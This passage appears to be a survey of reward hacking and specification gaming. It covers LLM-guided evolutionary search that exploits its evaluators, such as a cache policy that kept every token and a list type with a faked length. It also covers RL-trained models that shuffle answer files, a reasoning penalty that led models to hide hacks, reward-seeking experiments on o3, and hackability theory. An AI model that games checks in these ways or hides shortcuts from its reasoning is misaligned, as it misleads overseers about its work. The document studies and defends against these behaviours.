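4. Run the edited program and score it.
5. Store the program with its score, and repeat.

Many systems also divide the population into "islands", which evolve separately and now and then exchange their best programs.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. The evolved programs were usually search procedures. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and its score was the quality of the construction it found. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of constructions.

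In a single edit, a language model can make several changes that only work together, which random mutation seldom does. This makes it easier to find real improvements, but also more elaborate exploits of the evaluator.

### A cache policy that kept everything

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache. For a long prompt, the cache can take up as much memory as the model. An eviction policy chooses which tokens' results to discard. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve.

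Each candidate rated the tokens and returned the positions to keep. The evaluator compressed the cache to those positions and measured how well the model did on RULER, a set of long-prompt tasks scored out of 100.

Two of four runs produced policies that supposedly discarded 88% of the cache but actually kept every token. These policies scored 95.6, and the model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded. Poudel and colleagues found the scores suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens the policies had kept and discovered the error.

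The original code selected tokens by reordering their positions so that the highest-rated came last, then keeping only the last few. The language model's edit removed the second step. For example, if there are ten tokens and room for two, and the reordered list is 4, 1, 9, 0, 6, 3, 8, 5, 2, 7, the original code returns 2 and 7, while the edited code returns all ten.

The evaluator measured only the quality of the answers and did not count the positions. Answers are generally best when the model has the whole prompt. The memory limit made the task hard, but it was enforced only by code that the search could change. Once Poudel and colleagues restored the cut, one policy scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The best existing method in their comparison scored 70.6.

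They then had the evaluator count the positions each policy returned and reject the policy as invalid if the number was wrong, instead of just scoring it low. Policies that keep tokens in blocks of 20 cannot always match the limit exactly, so the evaluator mainly checks that their positions are distinct and in range. A policy that kept everything would pass both checks. The protection therefore works only if the search does not change the code that selects blocks, or if the evaluator also tests whether a policy keeps every position, as Poudel and colleagues propose.

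### A good family of programs, found and dropped

The same exploit did more damage in a longer run. Poudel and colleagues' best policy, FRC, rates a token by a weighted sum of three signals: how much attention it gets from the end of the prompt, how much its neighbours get, and the most it gets from any one group of the model's attention heads. FRC scored about 91 with 83% of the cache discarded. But the search started from a policy that already used these three signals, and evolution added only about 0.2 points by adjusting their weights.

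They launched three runs of 1,500 iterations to see whether evolution could find this family from a distant start. Two stopped before saving any results, and the third took about three weeks. At iteration 1,073, its best program used exactly the three FRC signals, with different weights, and scored 90.7. The search did not keep that program, and by iteration 1,264 the leader was a new one that scored 95.6 and had the missing cut again.

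This time the edit changed the selection step, which the designers had thought was locked. Comments in the file marked the region that could be changed, and the selection step was outside it. But OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention the markers, and the tool that applied the edits did not reject changes outside that region. The good program came from a separate lineage in which the selection step happened to be intact.

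The three signals were still as useful for rating tokens as before. But a policy that keeps everything scores the same whatever its ratings are, so once the exploit had spread, selection no longer favoured good rating rules over bad ones.

Poudel and colleagues reported the program from iteration 1,073 as the run's result and treated the later score as a measurement error. This is reasonable, since the later program did not do the task, and they explain the choice openly. Still, they chose a result from the middle of a run, knowing which signals they hoped to see. They acknowledge that one completed run cannot show whether the search finds this family reliably or found it by luck. It would be cleaner to apply the corrected check to every stored program and report the best that passes, and better still to repeat the run with the check in place from the start.

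### A redefined length and a check with gaps

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Exploits were a frequent failure. One user described a program that defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it. Another user often "thought it was doing well" when "it was cheating".

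The study does not give the code for the false list, but the trick is easy in Python. Python finds the length of an object by running a function that belongs to the object's type. A candidate can define its own type of list, in which that function always returns one million. If the score is the number of points in a construction, a construction with ten points then scores one million. This works even though AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function. A safer evaluator would have the candidate output its answer as plain numbers, then use a separate program to count them.

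Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" too. One source of it was weak verifiers that checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose, for example, that a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

is exactly zero at every tested point and negative everywhere else. This is the aliasing problem from the rocking body again, and testing more points only forces the search to find a faster wave. The verifier needs a bound that covers the gaps, such as a limit on how steeply the function can change.

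### A frozen proxy for a fluorescent protein

Researchers often train a fast model to predict the result of a slow test. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why by comparing how long two tests take. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, and a program can verify it exactly in about 0.6 seconds, but charging and discharging a real battery 100 times takes about four days.

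Liu and colleagues used green fluorescent protein, which glows under blue or ultraviolet light, to show the danger of searching beyond a proxy's training examples. Researchers had already measured the brightness of many variants. The team trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein, then used it without further training to guide a search over a wider range. As the search moved away from the training examples, the proxy's scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence of the selected proteins fell to about 2.9.

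The proxy failed here even though nobody had forgotten a check. A proxy can be accurate on everything its designer has tested and still fail, because the search keeps the candidates with the highest predicted scores, including those the proxy overrates most.

Evolutionary search can also exploit large language models used as evaluators. Dharna and colleagues describe a search for prompts that would get a chatbot to give unsafe answers. A second model rated how unsafe each answer was, and a quality-diversity archive kept the highest-rated prompts. Some prompts instead caused the rating model to class safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced the ratings with a judge that compared answers with one another and found it harder to exploit, though the account gives no figures.

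### How one inflated score takes over a population

An exploit that outranks the legitimate programs can spread quickly. In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments, each island held at most five programs, and the parent of each new program came from the top fifth 70% of the time. On a full island the top fifth is one program, so an exploit in first place would be the parent of at least 70% of the island's new programs. If every child inherited the exploit and the island kept its five best programs, the exploit would fill the island after about five new programs on average. The periodic exchange of top programs between islands would then carry it to the others.

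After that, a program that performs the real task better without using the exploit cannot survive, because it still scores lower than the programs that use it. The search has stopped making progress on the real goal, even if scores continue to rise.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they examined 600 logged runs for *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finished quickly. The evaluator accepted schedules that left transactions out, and one winning program scheduled only 3 of the 300. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had reached the exploit's score. In three runs, all the stored top programs used the exploit.

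The exploit also distorted the comparison between search methods. One evolutionary method appeared to beat independent sampling, in which a language model writes each program from scratch, by a factor of 5.06. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that placed every transaction, the factor fell to 1.02.

A search does not always lose its best valid result when an exploit takes over. In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments, programs had to fit 26 circles into a unit square and maximise the sum of their radii. Without protection, some runs reported scores above ten billion. Yet the best program from those runs that did not use the exploit scored 2.63599, as good as any from the protected runs. It may have appeared before the exploit spread, or on an island that the exploit had not reached.

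Simple arithmetic shows that those scores were impossible. The circles' areas cannot add up to more than 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so the sum of the 26 radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Checking scores against this limit takes almost no computing time, but it would miss an exploit that scored 2.64 by letting the circles overlap slightly.

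### Checking the answer exactly

The most dependable evaluators test only the finished object, not how the program made it. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a simple evaluator of this kind, which rejects any malformed output before computing a score. Oved and colleagues' results support this approach. Three of their five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The other two, for circle packing and a triangle geometry problem, validated the output, and no exploit won on either.

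But Ishibashi and colleagues' scores above ten billion also came from circle packing. They do not explain how those exploits worked. The difference probably arose partly because the evaluation code was in the same repository as the candidate, and the language model had full access to its working files. An exact check protects the search only if the candidate cannot change the check or the data it uses.

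Rerunning a winning candidate may not expose a false score. In Cloudcast, a task to minimise the cost of sending data between cloud regions, the evaluator took the price of each connection from the plan that the candidate submitted. A plan with false prices therefore got the same low cost every time. Oved and colleagues caught this only by comparing the plan's network with the real one.

Passing a finite set of tests does not prove a general claim. AlphaEvolve found a construction for a problem about sets of points that contain a line in every direction. A second AI system derived a proof that the construction worked, and a third wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one.

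For many programs no such proof is practical, and the best alternative is to test them on new cases. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports on evolved software that guides language models through security-sensitive coding tasks. One version scored a perfect 100 on the 30 tasks used during the search, up from 46.7 for the original, but this score was an artefact. Other versions assumed the kinds of bug that were common in those tasks, including one that assumed every bug involved reading past the end of a block of memory. Fresh tasks with other bugs would reveal this flaw, provided that their results are never used for selection.

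### Limits on what the language model may edit

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, recommend restricting the language model's edits. They evolved programs for ten problems in computer systems and found that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file. In one task, the program had to place language models on processors with limited memory. One rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit and caught the resulting error so that the program kept running. In the Cloudcast task, rewritten programs left out some of the data and cut the apparent cost by 90%.

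Restricting the search to small edits within a marked region should prevent both exploits, since the memory limit and the data handling can sit outside that region. Cheng and colleagues give examples but no rates, so it is unclear how much the restriction reduces exploits. The restriction also has to be enforced. Poudel and colleagues used small edits and a marked region, but the search still changed code outside it. They estimate that about ten lines of code would make OpenEvolve reject such edits.

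A strict limit does not prevent exploits inside the permitted region, such as the list with a false length. Another exploit came from a task about spreading work evenly among the "experts" that make up some language models. The program achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by changing the evaluator to require at least one copy of every expert.

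The restriction also has a drawback, because some good programs need a different structure. Cheng and colleagues suggest first removing from the file any code that does not need to evolve, then starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

### A second model that reviews candidates

Ishibashi and colleagues had a second language model read each program after scoring and exclude suspected exploits from the pool of parents. The table gives the best score from two runs under each condition. For the runs without review, the researchers removed scores above 3 afterwards.

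| Model writing the programs | Could consult past attempts | Share flagged as exploits | Best with review | Best without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits and have a greater need for review. The shares that the reviewer flagged fit the first claim, but they come from two models on one task. The smaller model did all the reviewing, and the figures omit any exploits it missed.

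The best scores give little support to the second claim, because review did not raise the best honest score under any condition. Review also used part of a fixed budget, so the larger model produced about a quarter fewer programs with it. Its clearest benefit was that the reported winner was a real solution without anyone removing false ones by hand. That could matter a great deal on a task with no obvious maximum score.

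AlphaEvolve's designers have a language model check the task and the evaluation function for known weaknesses before a run starts. Bäuerle and colleagues found this review effective against common exploits, but new ones still emerged during the runs. Users dealt with these by starting a short run, watching what it did, correcting the evaluator and starting again.

A reviewer that decides which programs can reproduce is also part of the fitness function. Selection will favour programs that the reviewer wrongly accepts, just as the search for unsafe answers favoured prompts that led the rating model to make errors.

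### Evaluators updated during the search

A proxy that becomes less accurate as the search moves away from its training data can be retrained during the search. In Liu and colleagues' system, also called Janus, a language model writes the proxies as short programs, and Janus fits their parameters to results from the slow test. It scores each proxy mainly on whether it ranks the best candidates at the top, since errors on poor candidates matter little. Janus uses the proxies only to choose which candidates to test next. A candidate must pass the slow test before it can become a parent, so an overrated candidate wastes one test but cannot take over the population.

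Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a search without proxies on five tasks, with three runs each. Janus came within 1% of the other search's final improvement with 59.1% fewer slow tests on average. The reduction ranged from 17% on an optical device to 83% on a stock-control problem. When they stopped the proxies from evolving, the final improvement fell by 13% on one task and 34% on another. Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as much language-model text per slow test, so it is worth using only if each test takes a lot of time or computation.

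The "real" tests in these experiments were also simulations. The battery score, for example, came from a simplified battery model and a formula that predicts lifetime from early wear. Janus keeps its proxies close to that simulator, but it would not detect an exploit of the simulator itself, like the twitching swimmers that gained energy from errors in Sims's physics simulation.

Updating the evaluator can make matters worse without an outside test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an evaluator and the system it judges can converge on the same errors. It recommends tying the evaluator to outside evidence of what people want, or to rigorous adversarial competition.

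### Smooth scores and strict ones

Researchers disagree about whether invalid programs should receive partial credit. Cheng and colleagues recommend smooth scores, which change gradually as a program improves, and would give an invalid program a low score instead of zero so that the search keeps any good ideas in it. Georgiev and colleagues likewise found that AlphaEvolve performs best with smooth scores and sometimes has difficulty without them. Poudel and colleagues reject invalid programs outright, because partial credit would reward exploits that break the rules.

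In this invented version of the cache task, a policy may keep 12 of 100 tokens.

| Policy | Tokens kept | Quality of answers | Zero if over the limit | Minus 0.2 per extra token | Minus 1 per extra token | Ranked below all valid policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the limit | 12 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Slightly over | 14 | 80 | 0 | 79.6 | 78 | −2 |
| Keeps everything | 100 | 96 | 0 | 78.4 | 8 | −88 |

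With the small penalty, both invalid policies score higher than the valid one. The larger penalty puts the policy that keeps everything below the valid one, but the policy slightly over the limit still scores highest, and only a penalty of more than 5 points per token would prevent that. Scoring both invalid policies at zero keeps them below the valid one but gives no credit for coming closer to the limit. The function in the last column scores valid policies on quality and invalid ones only on how far they exceed the limit, which avoids both problems.

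Strict rejection does little harm in the cache task because valid policies are easy to write, but a strict threshold on quality is riskier. Poudel and colleagues stored only programs that scored at least 45 in a quick first test. When they started a search from a policy based on a very different signal, none of its descendants passed in 500 iterations, and the best scored 6.2. This is another example of the bootstrap problem, though a lower threshold might not have been enough to close so large a gap.

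One of the mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study faced the same choice. The task was to slice every edge in a set using as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of flat cuts) as possible. AlphaEvolve easily found a solution with the obvious number of cuts, but nothing then indicated whether a new attempt was closer to succeeding with one fewer. The AlphaEvolve team suggested giving credit to sets of hyperplanes that missed a few edges, with a high penalty for each missed edge.

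The penalty can be set so that the highest possible score always belongs to a complete set of cuts. Suppose each cut subtracts 1 point and each missed edge subtracts 1.5. Six cuts that slice every edge score −6, five that miss one edge score −6.5, and five that miss ten score −20, so a near miss scores much higher than a bad one. Adding a cut through a missed edge subtracts 1 point but removes at least 1.5 points of penalty, so any incomplete set can be improved by adding cuts.

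This makes the best score safe to reward, but partial credit could still be deceptive. The mathematician warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. If so, partial credit could lead the search towards sets of five cuts that no small change can complete.

Cheng and colleagues also tried repairing failed programs instead of giving them partial credit. One candidate program for reordering tables exceeded its 600-second limit. The language model tried again and produced a version that finished in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

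## Language models trained on task scores

Developers also use automatic scores to train language models by reinforcement learning. A set of tests, a formula or another language model scores each answer. This training can stall on a worthless behaviour, as the search for walkers did.

### A shuffled answer file

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes how Horizon Research, Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University trained a language model to write machine-learning programs. They built 5,758 tasks, many from competitions on the data-science website Kaggle. Each task has public data, hidden answers and a sample submission (a dummy file in the required format). The model writes a program, a sandbox runs it, and a script compares the program's predictions with the hidden answers.

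On difficult tasks, the reward quickly levelled off at a very low value, especially for the smaller models in early experiments. Looking at individual cases, the team found programs that randomly shuffled the sample submission and submitted the result.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a real attempt works one time in ten and scores 0.6 when it does, while a program that crashes scores 0. Real attempts then score 0.06 on average. If a shuffled file always scores 0.1, training favours shuffling. Like the rocking body, shuffling is both an exploit and a stall, because no series of small changes to a random file turns it into a trained predictor.

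The training method gives extra weight to the best of 16 programs written for the same prompt, which helps only if at least one of them is a real solution. About 81% of these groups contain a solution when one attempt in ten works, but only 1.6% do when one in a thousand works.

The reward scale can make this problem worse. The top of the scale is the best score so far on a task, and the bottom depends partly on the 16th best, so that small differences between good programs still affect the reward. But if the best 16 scores all come from shuffled files and lie between 0.09 and 0.11, the scale runs from 0.085 to 0.11, and the shuffled file that happened to score highest gets the full reward.

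The team added a judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, which checks each program before it runs. If the judge detects reward hacking, the program does not run and gets a reward of −0.5. In the invented example, the judge would need to catch only about 7% of shuffled files for shuffling to earn less on average than a real attempt. But if it wrongly flagged more than about 11% of real attempts, those attempts would earn less than zero on average, and the model would score higher by writing programs that crash.

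The account of this repair includes no before-and-after reward figures, so it is unclear how much the judge helped. The finished model won medals on 60.61% of benchmark tasks, up from 39.39% for the model it was built from, but that gain comes from the whole training process.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

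During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise means 26% more hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The drop in terminology therefore makes the penalty look far more effective than it was.

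Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point and the penalty subtracts 2 whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by not using the shortcut or by not mentioning it, but it keeps the point only if it uses the shortcut. Training can therefore favour leaving the shortcut out of the reasoning, even if the model has no information about the penalty.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but not that it caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

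### Loopholes closed one at a time

A designer can instead forbid each exploit as it appears. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this on 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations, such as US drug-patent law and airline ticket rules, and removed amendments that had closed loopholes so they could check whether a model found the same ones.

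The model reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan. A second language model translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their effects and adds up the points. A plan that breaks a rule earns no points. After each round, the program turns every successful loophole into a new rule and adds it to the prompt.

A valid plan earns 0.5 points, or 1 point if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 point for its rank among the plans in the same round. A plan can earn 1.5 points even after scores have fallen far below their peak, so training still rewards the model for finding any loopholes that remain.

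In ten rounds of six plans each, the model found loopholes matching 61% of the real amendments. One airline plan was to book a cheap route through the real destination, get off there, carry only hand luggage and keep frequent-flyer accounts off the booking. It matched nine of the ten amendments to the airline rules.

Liu and colleagues then extended five of the runs to 100 rounds.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Rules added | Round with the best score, counting from 0 | Real amendments matched |
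|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The model kept finding loopholes after its scores had peaked. Many of the added rules banned the visible step that had earned points but not the underlying mechanism, so the model reused the mechanism in later plans with more compliant wording. Edmond's limit on signal speed, by contrast, excluded a whole class of false gliders.

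By the last round, the rules blocked every plan in four of the five systems and let 17% through in the airline system. But these pass rates alone do not show whether the rules would also have blocked honest plans.

Larger penalties did not solve the problem either. When Liu and colleagues multiplied every penalty in the score by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. Suppose one social-media exploit earns 300 points but gets the account suspended, which carries a 100-point penalty. Another exploit earns 250 and goes undetected, and a plan with no exploit earns 40. The first exploit scores highest without penalties, and the second scores highest with normal ones. Multiplying the penalty by 20 pushes the first exploit's score below zero, but the second, which incurs no penalty, still scores 210 points more than the plan with no exploit.

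The study also compared reinforcement learning with an evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, using the same score and number of plans. EvoPrompt had a language model combine and alter earlier plans without changing the model itself. On the real regulations, where several loopholes interact, EvoPrompt matched 53% of the amendments and reinforcement learning matched 61%. Both methods found about 52% of the loopholes planted in 20 other systems. On fictional versions of those systems, EvoPrompt found 59% and reinforcement learning found 52%.

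These results come from a simulator run by a language model, and another model matched loopholes to amendments. Its output agreed with human labels in 93 of 100 sampled cases. Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a mechanism and do not estimate the damage it could do in real institutions.

### Does training teach a habit of pleasing the grader?

Language models trained on task scores may have learned a separate trick for each task, or they may have learned to infer what the grader rewards and produce it. Researchers call the second possibility reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that pursues the task itself behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

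Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what a model believes about each. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same task, and the difference in their behaviour showed how far they followed the grader.

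They did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a contrast between the grader's preference and the users' as a test, and submitted the code that users were supposed to prefer.

The main experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by being dishonest. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

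| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. The documents claiming that the grader rewards honesty caused the large change, so the model's honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it predicted would earn reward.

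Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as double quotation marks in code, across 14 coding evaluations. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and developers and left out the grader. This suggests that later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents. The control is imperfect because a model that gave users and developers equal weight would show no difference between them, however well it had learned the documents.

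A further experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Training it to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results do not show that every trained language model is a reward-seeker. The trend in o3 varied between evaluations, the versions tested had no safety training, and the beliefs were artificial. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A model might think about graders when it writes code but rarely in ordinary conversation.

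Other work also suggests that reward hacking can generalise to new tasks. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training a model on examples of hacking that did minor harm raised its rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking did serious harm. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so this required only limited generalisation.

### Why varied training might favour the habit

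*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work in many environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant.

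Suppose training lasts 20 rounds and a strategy's weight doubles in every round in which it earns a reward. Suppose also that reward-seeking starts with a thousandth of the weight of an ordinary habit but earns rewards in every environment, while each habit earns them in only one.

With a single environment, reward-seeking and the habit both double 20 times, so reward-seeking stays a thousand times rarer. With two environments and ten rounds in each, reward-seeking still doubles 20 times but each habit doubles only ten times, so reward-seeking ends up about as common as each habit. With 20 environments, each habit doubles once, and reward-seeking ends up with about 524 times the weight of any one habit.

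Trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it would spread just as fast as reward-seeking if graders always rewarded it. Whether training favours helpfulness or reward-seeking therefore depends on how often graders reward something the user does not want, such as a shuffled file, and not on variety.

### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan (2026) publishes results from its own tests in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker's cheating rate is the share of runs, across 25 scenarios, in which an AI agent cheated on its task.

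| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates come from chosen test scenarios, and ordinary work may offer far fewer chances to cheat. They also do not show why a model cheated. A low rate could mean that a model rarely cheats, but it could also mean that the model recognised the test and behaved better because of it.

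*Why do models task game* examines whether one general tendency makes a model behave badly on many tasks, mainly by studying the model DeepSeek v4 Pro. It also considers other shared causes, such as the developer's priorities. The wide gap between Google's two models suggests that the developer is at most part of the explanation.

### What an evolved walker cannot do

Someone who evolves walkers would recognise much of this. Shuffled files and unmentioned shortcuts can spread through trial, scoring and repetition alone. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reliably earn high rewards without representing reward internally.

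The analogy fails once a model represents its grader. A walker's control network does not represent the fitness function, so if the experimenter starts scoring height instead of distance, the gait changes only through selection over later generations. The late version of o3, by contrast, changed its behaviour on the promise task after reading documents about the grader, without further practice on the task.

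When a designer corrects a walker's score, the old exploit no longer raises it, and the walkers that use the exploit die out. A reward-seeking model might learn only that this particular grader now checks for the exploit, and continue to search for what other graders miss. Testing in more varied conditions exposes a walker that relies on flat ground, but it may not expose a reward-seeking model. If the model predicts every grader correctly, it scores well in every test, so training does not penalise its reward-seeking.

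An evolved walker keeps its gait when nobody is scoring it, but a language model that has learned to seek approval may then stop doing what its developers intended.

But this difference does not depend on whether a system was produced by evolution or reinforcement learning. A game agent that learned from scratch through reinforcement learning, like the boat that circled in the lagoon, is probably closer to the walkers. Evolutionary search that uses a language model to edit programs can be closer to o3, because the model may have information about how the evaluator works.

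## What theory says about when a proxy can be optimised safely

In most of the cases so far, designers learned that a proxy was unsafe by watching what it produced. Theorists have asked how much anyone could know before the search begins. Most of their results concern reinforcement learning, but many depend only on how a score ranks behaviours, so they also apply to fitness functions.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

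Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy with the real reward, which measures what the designer wants. The two are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the real reward. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_real(π′) < J_real(π)

where J is the expected total reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never make the real result worse.

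Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. The table shows three policies and two incomplete proxies.

| Policy | Real reward | Proxy: attic only | Proxy: attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleans all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the proxy counts only the attic, switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the real reward from 2 to 1, so the proxy is hackable with respect to the real reward. If the proxy also counts the bedroom, those two policies tie, and no other choice of rooms produces a wrong ranking. As a rule of thumb, a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than each detail the proxy includes.

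Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively, but the proxy counts each room as 1. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, although it is worth only 2.5 and the kitchen is worth 3. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same proxy would be unhackable.

### Why finite sets of policies are different

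A policy can also involve chance. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen but cleans the bedroom only nine times out of ten. On average, this policy scores 0.9 on the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom, and 1.9 on the real reward. Switching to the attic alone raises the proxy to 1 and lowers the real reward to 1. The two policies would tie harmlessly on the proxy if the robot always cleaned the bedroom, but even a tiny chance of skipping it makes the proxy rank the worse policy higher.

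Skalse and colleagues proved that a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This result assumes that the agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose actions at random, but it also holds among only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

A policy's expected reward is the sum of each action's reward, weighted by how often the policy takes that action. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward function increases in a particular direction. Stochastic policies fill a solid region, so if the proxy and the real reward increase in different directions, there is always a small step inside the region that raises one and lowers the other.

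A finite set of policies is a set of separate points, so such a step may not land on a policy. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any real reward and almost any finite set, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the real reward. They find one by gradually turning the real reward's direction until two policies tie for the first time, when no pair is yet in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the points must not all lie on one line. If they did, all the policies would tie at once.

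This guarantee has limited practical use because the construction starts from the real reward, which the designer usually cannot write down. The construction may also simplify that reward very little. For a world with two states, two actions and therefore four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that rewards could produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings, and that in each of these only one pair of policies could be tied without making all four equal.

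An evolutionary search tests a finite number of candidates, so a hackable proxy does no harm if the run never tests a pair that the proxy ranks wrongly. But nobody can predict exactly which candidates a run will test, and selection favours candidates whose proxy scores are too high. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs that a search would almost never find. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-written proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

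### When the simulator is wrong

Even an exact score can rank policies wrongly if the simulator is inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a matching result for simulators. If the agent can use any stochastic policy, a simulator whose ranking of policies differs from the real one must reverse the order of at least one pair, unless it gives every policy the same value. The more favourable result for finite sets of policies does not carry over to simulators.

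The paper also limits how serious a reversal can be. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ. Let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter when γ is the discount factor. Reality and the simulator cannot both favour opposite policies by more than

h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

With δ at 0.001 and γ at 0.9, this is about 0.09 out of a possible 10. With γ at 0.99, it is about 9 out of a possible 100, a share ten times as large. Longer trials therefore give simulator errors more time to build up.

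### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Hackability shows that a proxy can fail but doesn't explain how. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The numerical examples here are invented.

| Variant | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | If ability and luck vary equally, a robot that scores 10 m above average is on average only 5 m better |
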